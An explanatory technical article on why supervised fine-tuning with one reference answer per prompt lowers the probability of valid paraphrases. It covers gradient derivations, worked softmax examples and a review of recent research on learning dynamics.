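# Why fine-tuning on a single reference answer penalises valid paraphrases

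## How fine-tuning scores a response against one reference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with written responses. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The training data usually hold a single response for each prompt, the reference, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that exact text. Most prompts have other good answers, and nearly every answer has other good wordings, which the data leave out. Some researchers argue that SFT therefore penalises correct paraphrases along with errors, and that the resulting models overfit to phrasing. Whether they are right depends on how the training loss affects the omitted wordings and how much that matters in practice.

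### From text to a loss

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, divides language model training into three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, then trains it on a smaller corpus of instructions and correct responses. The last stage, preference alignment, is the only one that gives the model a direct comparison between two answers. Developers use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people have usually marked as better.

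The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter illustrates SFT with the question "What is the capital of France?" A model fresh from pretraining might follow it with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible continuation. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary without an entry for "lower", for instance, may still cover it with "low" and "er". Given some text, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

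$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with only four words in the vocabulary and the text "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The four have to add up to one, so "all" can gain probability only if at least one of the others loses some.

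When a model writes, it picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position. In training, a method called teacher forcing instead gives the model the prompt and the reference's earlier tokens at each position, regardless of what it would have written. The training program then reads off the probability the model assigns to the reference's next token. For example, if the reference begins "Ice floats because" and the model gives "since" a much higher probability than "because" as the third token, it still predicts the fourth token from "Ice floats because".

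Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T)$ the reference with its $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The SFT loss for this one response is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$. This quantity is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A reference token with probability 0.44 adds about 0.82 to it and one with probability 0.15 adds about 1.90; a token that the model already predicts with certainty adds nothing. Since the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, the sum equals minus the log of the probability of the entire reference. Lowering the loss and raising the probability of that exact sequence are the same thing. (Jurafsky and Martin divide by the number of tokens, which for a single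 response only changes the scale.)

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so a run of three epochs scores the model against every reference three times, with the same wording each time.

As the RLHF Book points out, SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, with two practical differences. Developers mask the prompt, so that only the response tokens count towards the loss, and they use a lower learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step). The open model OLMo 2, for example, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The NLL therefore has the same effect on alternative wordings in pretraining, but a pretraining corpus contains the same facts in many phrasings by different writers. An SFT dataset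 typically has one phrasing for each prompt, and further epochs repeat it.

### What the loss leaves out

Another way of writing the same loss makes the trouble with paraphrases easier to see. Cross-entropy measures how far a predicted distribution $p$ is from a target distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q, p) = -\sum_v q(v) \log p(v).$$

In SFT the target is one-hot, meaning that it assigns probability one to the reference token and zero to every other token. Every term of the sum except the reference token's is therefore multiplied by zero, which leaves minus the log of the probability of the reference token, exactly as in the NLL. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out that a one-hot target assumes the observed token is the only correct choice at its position, and they argue that this is rarely true in realistic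 SFT data.

Suppose a dataset pairs the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" with the reference "Ice floats because it is less dense than water." Three other responses are easy to write. For simplicity, we count each word as one token.

| Response | Verdict | First departure from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ice floats since it is less dense than water. | Correct, with a synonym | Third token: "since" for "because" |
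| Because it is less dense than water, ice floats. | Correct, reordered | First token: "Because" for "Ice" |
| Ice floats because it is more dense than water. | Wrong | Sixth token: "more" for "less" |

The loss has one term for each token of the reference. No term contains the probability of an alternative, such as "since" in third place, "Because" in first place or "more" in sixth place. These probabilities affect the loss only by reducing the probability left for the reference token. If "less" has a probability of 0.6 in sixth place, the loss there is about 0.51. It is the same whether the other 0.4 lies on "more", which would make the answer false, or on "lighter", which could begin a good explanation, because both words have a target of zero.

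Comparing whole responses with the reference, token by token, would not help either. The synonym swap and the wrong answer each differ from the reference in one word, while the reordering differs at every position. Counting matching positions would give the wrong answer the same score as one correct paraphrase and a much higher score than the other.

The loss for this example therefore doesn't distinguish the two paraphrases from the error. A fine-tuned model may still treat them very differently, because pretraining has probably given "since" a fair probability after "Ice floats", and other examples in the dataset may contain sentences built like the reordered one. But that knowledge comes from outside this example, and nothing in the example's own update exempts correct wordings.

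### How many correct responses there are

This matters in practice because prompts usually have many correct responses. A prompt can have several correct answers, and an answer can have several wordings.

Many questions that people ask chatbots have more than one valid answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that they allow multiple valid responses, about three times the 8,817 it classed as closed-ended. These counts depend on one model's judgement and a filtered set of queries, so the ratio may differ in a given SFT dataset. Closed-ended questions also allow different wordings. The question about France has one correct answer, but "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence all give it.

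The number of wordings is harder to estimate. The best-known attempt comes from machine translation, where the source sentence largely fixes the meaning, so correct translations differ mostly in wording. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, 24 words long on average, and asked annotators to record as many correct English translations as they could. There were too many to type out individually, so the annotators entered equivalents for short phrases and combined these into networks for longer ones, in which every path from start to finish is one translation. A fragment of one network has three ways of naming an approval rate and three ways of saying that the rate was nearly zero, which makes nine sentences from six phrases. A 24-word sentence has many such points of choice, and the number of options at each one multiplies the total.

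A single annotator's network contained a median of 1.5 million translations for an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million for a Chinese one. Combining all annotators' networks raised the medians to 21 billion for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese.

Those figures are rough and could be too high or too low. Some paths are not good English. Dreyer and Marcu showed three judges the paths closest to actual human and machine translations, and about one in ten was not rated "grammatical" by any judge. The networks also omit some translations that professionals produced independently. On average, the edit distance between such a translation and the nearest path was 19% of the translation's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. An error of a factor of ten either way would hardly matter here. Even the smaller counts, from one annotator working for about two hours, make a single reference one acceptable sequence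 among millions, and many SFT responses are much longer than 24 words.

How much valid answers can differ depends on the task, though the choice of measure makes a large difference. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) converted several human-written references for the same input into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how widely the vectors spread. They scaled the spread so that a value of about 1 corresponds to texts drawn at random from the same task. Translation scored 0.15, paraphrase generation 0.35, peer review 0.61, image captioning 0.62, story writing 0.90 and dialogue 0.92.

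Translation ranks as the most constrained of the six tasks on Chitale and colleagues' scale, even though a sentence can have billions of correct translations. The two findings are compatible because sentences with the same meaning have similar embeddings even when their words differ. The scale therefore mostly measures variety of content, whereas Dreyer and Marcu counted variety of expression. The SFT loss operates on tokens, so variety of expression is enough to create valid alternatives, even when everyone agrees on the answer.

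### The claim and its premises

In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a training method that skips unlikely reference tokens. To motivate it, they argue that training on the usual loss "indiscriminately suppresses all non-reference tokens", including those in valid paraphrases. They say this penalises flexibility of meaning and drives the model toward "surface-form overfitting", a close fit to the particular words of the training responses. They add that supervised fine-tuning "inherently overpenalizes paraphrastic variants" because it treats equivalent wordings as incorrect predictions.

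Rahman and Pokharel (2026) report a similar result for a simpler setting in *Rethinking Structured Generation*, which studies systems that turn a request into a database query or a chart. Their system scores several candidates, each a complete answer. They prove that a loss built on one annotated candidate directly lowers the score of every other candidate, including equally valid ones.

A language model scores tokens, and a paraphrase is a long chain of them, so training has no single score for "the paraphrase" to push down in this way. *ProFit* moves from tokens to paraphrases within one sentence, and that step needs an argument. The word "overpenalizes" also needs justifying. Probabilities add up to one, so any training that makes the reference more likely makes something else less likely, and calling the penalty excessive assumes some idea of the right amount.

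Taken apart, the claim rests on five premises, which the following sections test in turn:

1. The gradient of the SFT loss lowers the logit of every token other than the reference token.
2. Those tokens include valid alternatives, that is, tokens that can begin an equally correct continuation. The translation networks leave little doubt that this is often so, but it is not so everywhere. After "The capital of France is", there may be very few acceptable tokens besides "Paris".
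3. Suppressing the token at which a paraphrase departs from the reference also suppresses the paraphrase as a whole. This is less obvious than it looks. "Ice floats since it is less dense than water" shares most of its words with the reference, and training that makes "since" less likely could make the rest of the sentence more likely.
4. The suppression is excessive by some defensible standard, such as the range of wordings that competent writers would actually produce.
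5. The excess does harm: the model fits the wording of its training responses beyond what carries over to new prompts, and its answers are worse for it. No derivation can establish this, since it depends on how real models behave after real training runs.

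## What the gradient does to the reference token and to every alternative

The first of the five premises is that the SFT loss lowers the logit of every token except the reference token. This is correct and follows from calculus. But a token's probability can rise even as its logit falls, and this happens when the model had put most of its probability on some third token. So it isn't always true that every alternative becomes less likely, though papers often state this.

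### Deriving the gradient

Take one position in the reference and write $r$ for the reference token there. The loss at this position is minus the log of $p(r)$. Putting in the softmax formula splits it into two terms:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} = -z_r + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

The first term contains only the logit of the reference token. The second contains every logit in the vocabulary, and this is how alternatives enter a loss that never mentions them. Its derivative with respect to $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum, which is just $p(v)$. The first term contributes −1 when $v$ is the reference token and nothing otherwise. Therefore

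$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_r} = p(r) - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p(v) \quad \text{for } v \neq r.$$

In both cases, the gradient with respect to the token's logit is its predicted probability minus its target probability. This rule holds for cross-entropy with any target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives it for image classifiers and notes that the gradient always lies between −1 and 1. Ren and Sutherland (2025) start from the same difference when they analyse SFT in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

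Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$:

$$z_r \leftarrow z_r + \eta\,(1 - p(r)), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v - \eta\, p(v).$$

Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the loss has a positive derivative with respect to every alternative's logit, and gradient descent lowers that logit. This proves the first premise if training can adjust each logit at this position independently. In a real network, the logits all come from shared weights, so an update for one token also changes the logits at other positions and for other prompts.

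The size of the push on an alternative depends only on its probability. Suppose that in the sixth position of the ice example, "less" again has a probability of 0.6, while "more" and "lighter" have 0.15 each. One step of size 1 raises the logit of "less" by 0.4 and lowers the logits of the wrong word "more" and the valid word "lighter" by 0.15 each. If pretraining has made "lighter" more likely than "more", as one would hope, the step lowers the logit of "lighter" further.

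The pushes also weaken as $p(r)$ rises during training. The reference logit rises by $1 - p(r)$ times the step size, and the other logits fall by the same amount in total. That amount is 0.1 times the step size at $p(r) = 0.9$ and 0.01 times the step size at 0.99, and it reaches zero only when the reference token has all the probability.

### Logits flowing from all tokens to one

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe this update as a flow in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. To motivate their training method, GEM, they prove that the gradient of the usual loss breaks down into separate transfers of logit, one from each alternative to the reference token. The size of each transfer equals the alternative's probability. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the reference, the transfers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the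 reference token receives 0.8 in total.

Li and colleagues object to two features of this flow. First, it takes probability from all other tokens alike. When the training text is "I like coffee", some of the probability "coffee" gains comes from "tea", which fits the context just as well and which the model learned in pretraining to treat as related. They argue that this may harm generalisation and contribute to forgetting. Second, the flow continues until the probabilities of all the other tokens are close to zero. They would rather stop once the reference token is the most probable, since a model that always picks its most probable token would then already produce it.

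Both descriptions are accurate for logits, but a logit does not measure an amount of anything. Adding 3 to every logit in the vocabulary changes no probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Finding how a transfer of logits affects the probabilities therefore requires a separate calculation.

### One step after "I am"

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-line reaction to good news and the reference begins "I am glad". After "I am", the model gives "happy" a probability of 0.50, "glad" 0.30, "pleased" 0.15 and "sad" 0.05. For simplicity, these four words are the whole vocabulary. "Happy" and "pleased" are valid alternatives, and "sad" is an error.

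One step of size 1 changes the four logits by −0.50, +0.70, −0.15 and −0.05. Multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to the change in its logit gives 0.303, 0.604, 0.129 and 0.048. Dividing these by their total, 1.084, gives the new probabilities, which sum to one.

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.280 | −44% |
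| glad (reference) | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.557 | +86% |
| pleased | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.119 | −21% |
| sad | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.044 | −12% |

All three alternatives lose probability, and the wrong word loses the smallest fraction of its probability. About 98% of what "glad" gains comes from the two correct words. Some of that is unavoidable because they started with 93% of the probability outside "glad", but the gradient reduces their probability by more than a proportional amount.

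As a result, the step also weakens the model's preference for the right alternatives over the wrong one, even though the reference contains no information about which is better. "Happy" was 10 times as likely as "sad" before the step and is 6.4 times as likely after it. This happens because the update shrinks the gap between any two alternatives' logits by the step size times the difference between their probabilities. With steps of size 1 or smaller, the order never reverses, so "happy" stays ahead of "sad", but its lead shrinks at every step.

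### When an alternative gains probability

A small step always raises $p(r)$, so it always lowers the total probability left for the alternatives, but individual alternatives can still gain. Several papers nonetheless treat the fall in all three alternatives as a general law. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) states that, as the reference token gains, the probabilities of competing tokens are "forced to decrease". Liu and colleagues likewise write that the gradient drives the probabilities of the alternatives toward zero.

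To see when, start from the standard formula for how a small change in the logits alters one probability, which *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out in an appendix:

$$\Delta p(v) \approx p(v)\left(\Delta z_v - \sum_u p(u)\,\Delta z_u\right).$$

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token gains probability if the change in its logit is above this average and loses probability if it is below. A token can therefore gain probability even when its logit falls, if the average falls further.

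For an SFT step, the reference token contributes $\eta\, p(r)(1 - p(r))$ to the average and each alternative contributes $-\eta\, p(u)^2$. With $C$ for the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, the reference token included, the average comes to $\eta\,(p(r) - C)$. Since the logit of an alternative changes by $-\eta\, p(v)$, its probability changes by

$$\Delta p(v) \approx \eta\, p(v)\,\big[\,C - p(r) - p(v)\,\big].$$

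So a very small step lowers the probability of $v$ only if

$$p(v) > C - p(r).$$

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* and call it the watershed. They study on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes text and a larger one rates each token. Each update has the form of an SFT step multiplied by the rating, so SFT corresponds to a rating fixed at 1. They checked the formula in simulations on random distributions over 100 tokens, and the predicted and measured changes agreed closely.

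$C$ is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is high when a few tokens hold most of the probability. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that the size of the whole update also depends on $C$ and is largest when the reference token is very unlikely and some other token is nearly certain. The threshold is also highest then.

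If the model instead gives "happy" 0.80, "glad" 0.10, "pleased" 0.08 and "sad" 0.02, and the reference is still "glad", the sum of squares is 0.657 and the threshold is 0.557. "Happy" is above the threshold, and "pleased" and "sad" are far below it. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.514 for "happy", 0.352 for "glad", 0.106 for "pleased" and 0.028 for "sad".

The probability of "pleased" has risen by about 32% and that of "sad" by about 40%, although the logits of both went down. "Happy" lost 0.286 of probability in this step. Only 0.252 of that went to "glad", and the remaining 0.034 went to "pleased" and "sad".

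Zhang and colleagues prove two results that limit this exception. The collision probability $C$ never exceeds the probability of the likeliest token. If that token is an alternative, it is therefore always above the threshold and loses probability. If it is the reference token, the threshold is zero or negative, so every alternative loses probability. An alternative can gain probability only when another alternative is more probable than the reference token and the distribution is concentrated enough for $C$ to exceed $p(r)$.

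Larger steps narrow the exception further. In the first example the threshold is 0.365 − 0.30 = 0.065, so "sad", at 0.05, lies just below it. A tiny step raises its probability by at most about 0.00002, but any step larger than about 0.11 lowers it, which is why the table shows a loss. The formula for $\Delta p(v)$ is a linear approximation of the softmax, and it soon becomes inaccurate because the reference token's share grows exponentially. Larger steps can turn a gain into a loss, but not the reverse. In the second example, a step of size 3 would lower all three alternatives.

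Step size may also explain a result that seems to support the general law. Ren and Sutherland derive the exact ratio of a token's probability after a step to its probability before it, and they plot one SFT step for a simple classifier with 50 classes. The probability of the reference class rose and those of the other 49 fell, a trend they call "quite consistent under different settings". In their set-up, the effective step on the logits is the learning rate, 0.5, multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector, so it may have been well above 0.5. The "happy" example with 0.80 shows that the trend has exceptions.

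The flow example, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, is a borderline case. The sum of squares is 0.30 and the reference token has probability 0.2, so the threshold is 0.30 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is exactly the fourth token's probability. That token's logit falls by 0.1, but to a first approximation its probability does not change.

This does little to help valid paraphrases. Only unlikely tokens can gain probability, and they gain whether they are right or wrong; in the example, the error gained proportionally more. The model's own first choice is certain to lose probability, and it loses the most even when it is a good word, as "happy" is.

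### Why the gains do not last

Repeating the step on the second example shows what becomes of the two words that gained.

| Steps of size 1 | happy | glad (reference) | pleased | sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.352 | 0.106 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.279 | 0.610 | 0.086 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.741 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.927 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

After the second step, "glad" is the most likely word, and from then on every alternative loses probability at every step. By the third step, "sad" is slightly less likely than it was at the start. "Happy" goes from 40 times as likely as "sad" to about 5 times as likely after ten steps.

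From any starting point, repeated steps bring $p(r)$ toward one and the probability of each alternative toward zero. Each step raises the logit of the reference token by $\eta\,(1 - p(r))$ and lowers that of an alternative by $\eta\, p(v)$, so the gap between them (reference minus alternative) always grows, even in a step that makes the alternative more probable. If $p(r)$ stayed below 0.99, every gap would grow by at least $0.01\eta$ per step, and so without limit, but large enough gaps would push $p(r)$ above 0.99. The same argument applies to any other ceiling below one.

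The reference token's probability approaches 1 slowly, because the gradient shrinks as it gets closer. In this toy setting, the alternatives' total probability eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so ten times as much training leaves about a tenth as much. It never reaches zero, since that would require an infinite gap between the logits.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code rounds the reference token's gradient to exactly zero once the token's probability is high enough, about 0.996 in the 16-bit number format bf16. The alternatives' gradients do not yet round to zero, so the code keeps lowering their logits after it has stopped raising the reference logit. With a corrected formula, the gap between the reference logit and the others kept growing in the paper's small networks unless they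 were trained with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. With weight decay and the usual optimiser settings, the gap levelled off when the alternatives' combined probability was about one hundred-millionth.

Those networks learned modular arithmetic over thousands of passes through the same data, while an SFT run may last only three, so how far real fine-tuning lowers the probability of alternatives has to be measured. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, looked at tokens that a base model had given a probability of at least 0.05, excluding the actual next token. After ordinary SFT on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, between 3.7% and 13.3% of these alternatives had fallen below 0.001.

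So the great majority did not come close to vanishing, but the measure is strict, and an alternative that drops from 0.30 to 0.01 doesn't count. Wang and colleagues also measured the base models' own solutions to mathematics problems, not the training responses, so their figures show how far the suppression carries over to other text. The losses could well be larger at the positions where the gradient acts directly.

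### The same result for whole candidates

Rahman and Pokharel use the same algebra in their proof about systems that score complete database queries or charts. In their system, a language model proposes candidates, five by default. The system converts each candidate into a graph of its parts and the relations between them, and a neural network scores each graph. A softmax over these scores gives each candidate a probability, and the single-reference loss is the negative log probability of the annotated candidate.

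Replacing tokens with candidates in the derivation above gives their Proposition 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of any candidate other than the reference equals that candidate's probability. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers the candidate's score, even if the candidate is a query that returns exactly the right data. Such cases are common in their benchmarks. Requests in nvBench, a collection of chart-drawing tasks, have 2.6 valid outputs on average.

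The proposition has the same limits as the result for tokens. It concerns scores, not probabilities, so an unlikely valid candidate can gain probability for a while if an invalid one has most of the probability. It also assumes the scores can change independently, although one network with shared weights produces them all.

Within those limits, it shows for whole answers what Liu and colleagues claim about paraphrases. It does not carry over directly to a language model, because a language model has no single score for a paraphrase. The probability of "Ice floats since it is less dense than water" is a product of nine factors, and training on the reference directly raises two of them, those for "Ice" and "floats".

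## From one token to a whole paraphrase

When a paraphrase opens with the same words as the reference, training on the reference makes those shared words more likely and the paraphrase's first different word less likely. Whether the whole paraphrase becomes less likely depends on which effect is larger and on how training changes the predictions for the paraphrase's remaining words. The loss for this example doesn't include those later predictions.

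### One direct penalty per paraphrase

Let $y'$ be a paraphrase that matches the reference up to position $k$ and has a different token there, the branch token. The log of its probability is then a sum of three parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) = \sum_{t<k} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;+\; \log \pi_\theta(y'_k \mid x, y^*_{<k}) \;+\; \sum_{t>k} \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}).$$

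The first part also appears in the SFT loss, with a minus sign, so training raises it. The second part is the branch token, and the gradient lowers its logit. The third part consists of predictions that follow text the reference doesn't contain, so under teacher forcing the loss doesn't include them. For example, the next word is "it" in both sentences, but this training example trains the model to predict "it" only after "Ice floats because", not after "Ice floats since".

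Training on the reference therefore directly penalises each paraphrase only once, however long it is, at the first token where it differs from the reference. The model becomes less likely to produce that token, but training has no direct effect on how well it continues the paraphrase afterwards.

The effect of fine-tuning on a paraphrase's probability depends on where the paraphrase branches from the reference. Suppose a model gives the reference token a probability of 0.6 at every position and two alternatives 0.2 each, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.05. Assume for now that predictions after text that departs from the reference don't change. Fine-tuning then multiplies a paraphrase's probability by 1.5 for each token it shares with the reference before the branch, and by 0.25 for the first token that differs.

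| Response | Shared opening | Effect of shared opening | Effect of branch token | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice floats because it is less dense than water. (reference) | 9 tokens | × 38 | none | × 38 |
| Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. | 8 tokens | × 25.6 | × 0.25 | × 6.4 |
| Ice floats since it is less dense than water. | 2 tokens | × 2.25 | × 0.25 | × 0.56 |
| Because it is less dense than water, ice floats. | none | × 1 | × 0.25 | × 0.25 |

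With the same penalty at the branch, one paraphrase becomes six times as likely as before and another becomes a quarter as likely. With these numbers, a paraphrase becomes more likely if it shares at least its first four tokens with the reference. All three paraphrases still become less likely relative to the reference, including the one whose own probability rises.

Training can raise the probability of the opening that the paraphrase shares with the reference, but only up to one. The eight tokens before "liquid" start with a joint probability of 0.017, so they can make the paraphrase at most about 60 times as likely. The probability of "liquid", where the paraphrase branches from the reference, can keep falling towards zero. Once it has fallen from 0.2 to below about 0.0034, the paraphrase is less likely than it was before training, even if the opening's probability has reached one. This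 happens later in training if the branch comes later in the sentence, and stopping training early may avoid it.

Short answers have no shared opening. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives the example of "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" as replies to 2+2. These differ from the first token, so training on any one of them penalises the other two without also reinforcing part of them.

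In longer responses, most positions offer little choice of token. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports that, in domains where the base models were already strong, between 73% and 81% of the training tokens had a probability above 0.55 before fine-tuning. The model was less sure of the reference token at the remaining positions. Wang and colleagues measured suppression on mathematics solutions and found between 29 and 49 alternatives above their 0.05 threshold per 100 positions, depending on the model. In one example from a training text, a step in an algebra problem begins "Now,". The model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of a third each, and the reference continued with "divide". Any of the three can introduce the same division, but training on this text lowers the logits of "let" and "we".

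### How training on one wording changes another

The same weights produce every prediction, so fine-tuning also changes the predictions after other text, which the table assumed stayed fixed. A model that learns to put "it" after "Ice floats because" will probably also become more likely to put "it" after "Ice floats since". That raises the third part of the sum, and it can help even a paraphrase that shares no opening with the reference.

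Ren and Sutherland derive a formula for this indirect effect. Write $\chi_u$ for a position in the training example, meaning the prompt together with the reference tokens so far, and $\chi_o$ for some other position to observe, such as the prompt followed by "Ice floats since". After one small step of gradient descent on $\chi_u$, the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens at $\chi_o$ change by

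$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o) \approx -\eta \, A(\chi_o)\, K(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G(\chi_u).$$

The rightmost term in the formula, $G$, is the logit gradient from before, the predicted distribution minus the one-hot target at the training position. It sets the direction and strength of the update.

$K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the model treats the two positions. Each logit at each position has a gradient, which describes how it responds to a small change in every parameter. $K$ contains the inner products of the gradients at $\chi_o$ with those at $\chi_u$. If the same parameter changes move both sets of logits, the entries are large, and training at $\chi_u$ also changes the logits at $\chi_o$. If the gradients are unrelated, the entries are near zero and the logits at $\chi_o$ barely change.

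$A$ depends only on the model's current prediction at $\chi_o$. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. The same average gave the threshold for when an alternative gains probability.

For a complete response, the effects of all the training positions add up. The earlier toy calculations are the special case where $K$ is the identity matrix when the two positions are the same and zero otherwise.

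A modest similarity can be enough to offset the penalty. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a small first step lowers the log-probability of the reordered sentence's branch token, "Because", by 0.36 times the step size. The sentence's eight remaining words all occur in the reference too. Suppose each receives a weakened copy of the update to the same word in the reference, with strength $\kappa$. Each word's log-probability then rises by $0.24\kappa$ times the step size, or $1.92\kappa$ for all eight, so the reordering becomes more likely overall whenever $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.19. Real kernels are much more complicated than a single number, but a long paraphrase has one branch token and many later tokens that could benefit.

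The formula covers a single training step. To reason about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that a training example's relative influence on different observed texts stays roughly stable. The kernel may grow or shrink, as long as the texts it links most strongly to the example remain much the same.

Ren and Sutherland could check this assumption directly only in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. There, the ranking of influences settled after the early epochs, although the size of the kernel kept changing. Computing the full kernel for language models takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, which they inferred from how much the predictions had changed. The bound was fairly steady. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because the kernel can change while the lower bound stays steady. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve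 Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) makes the same assumption for models that also take images. It cites Ren and Sutherland's check and adds that fine-tuning takes far fewer steps than pretraining.

### What happened to rephrasings during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland then measured the balance of the two effects. They took 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and used the preferred response to each prompt as the reference. They fine-tuned four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters).

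For 500 of the training prompts, they collected other texts that might follow the prompt. They had ChatGPT produce some of these by rewriting the reference, once keeping the meaning but changing the words as much as possible, and once keeping the format but changing the meaning. Every 25 updates, they computed the average log-probability of each kind of text. With four examples per update, an epoch took 1,250 updates.

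| Text scored after the prompt | Average log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The reference | Rose throughout |
| ChatGPT rephrasing with the same meaning | Rose slightly, then fell |
| ChatGPT rewrite with the same format and a changed meaning | Rose slightly, then fell |
| The less preferred response to the same prompt | Rose slightly, then fell |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
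| The reference for a different training prompt | Rose throughout, more slowly than the reference |
| The words of the reference in random order | Fell throughout |

In one comparison, the reference's average log-probability rose from about −130 to about −90, which multiplies a typical probability by roughly 10^17. If the paper's example is typical, the ChatGPT rephrasings shared little of the reference's opening. In that example, the reference is "You mentioned something about a cigarette smell, can you tell me what happened?" and the rephrasing starts "You brought up the issue of a cigarette odor". They differ from the second word, so the early rise in the rephrasings' probability probably came more from their similarity to the reference than from a shared prefix.

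Correctness doesn't explain that rise either, since the probability of an unrelated English sentence rose too. The models were learning something that applied to ordinary English, which raised the probability of all the fluent texts. The shuffled words lost probability from the start even though they include every word of the reference, so having the right words isn't enough if their contexts look nothing like those in training.

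Responses to other training prompts are a bigger problem for SFT. A reply about video games doesn't answer a question about cigarettes, but its probability after that question kept rising because the same run trained the model to produce it for another prompt. Meanwhile, the probability of a correct rephrasing of the right answer was falling. By the later epochs, a response's probability depended more on whether it had appeared word for word in the training data than on whether it had the right meaning. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could help explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

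Similarity to the reference did slow the fall in probability. Ren and Sutherland's baseline was the response each model gave before fine-tuning, which also lost probability. Rephrasings of the reference fell more slowly than this baseline, and rephrasings of the less preferred response fell at about the same rate. The pattern reversed when they trained on the less preferred response instead. Only the choice of reference had changed, so this is good evidence that learning one wording pushes up the probability of similar ones.

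It is less clear what makes a rewrite close to the reference answer. The format-preserving rewrites usually had higher probabilities than the meaning-preserving ones, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that SFT may be more sensitive to format than to meaning. But they had asked for the meaning-preserving rewrites to use words as different as possible, which would make those rewrites less likely under almost any model. ChatGPT also seems to have followed the instruction to change the meaning loosely. One of the printed rewrites that should have changed it still offers more help if the person describes their situation, as the original did. There is firmer evidence that the models treated all ChatGPT-written texts as similar, whatever they meant. Training on one ChatGPT rephrasing had more influence on other ChatGPT texts than on the human-preferred response it rephrased.

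### Why the fall comes later

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, describes the curves as the result of two opposing forces. Learning the reference pulls similar responses up, while the reference's own gain in probability pushes all other responses down. As the reference becomes more likely, $G$ shrinks, the pull weakens and the push takes over. Consistent with this, preferred responses from the test set, which resemble the references in style, generally began to fall in probability later than unrelated English sentences did.

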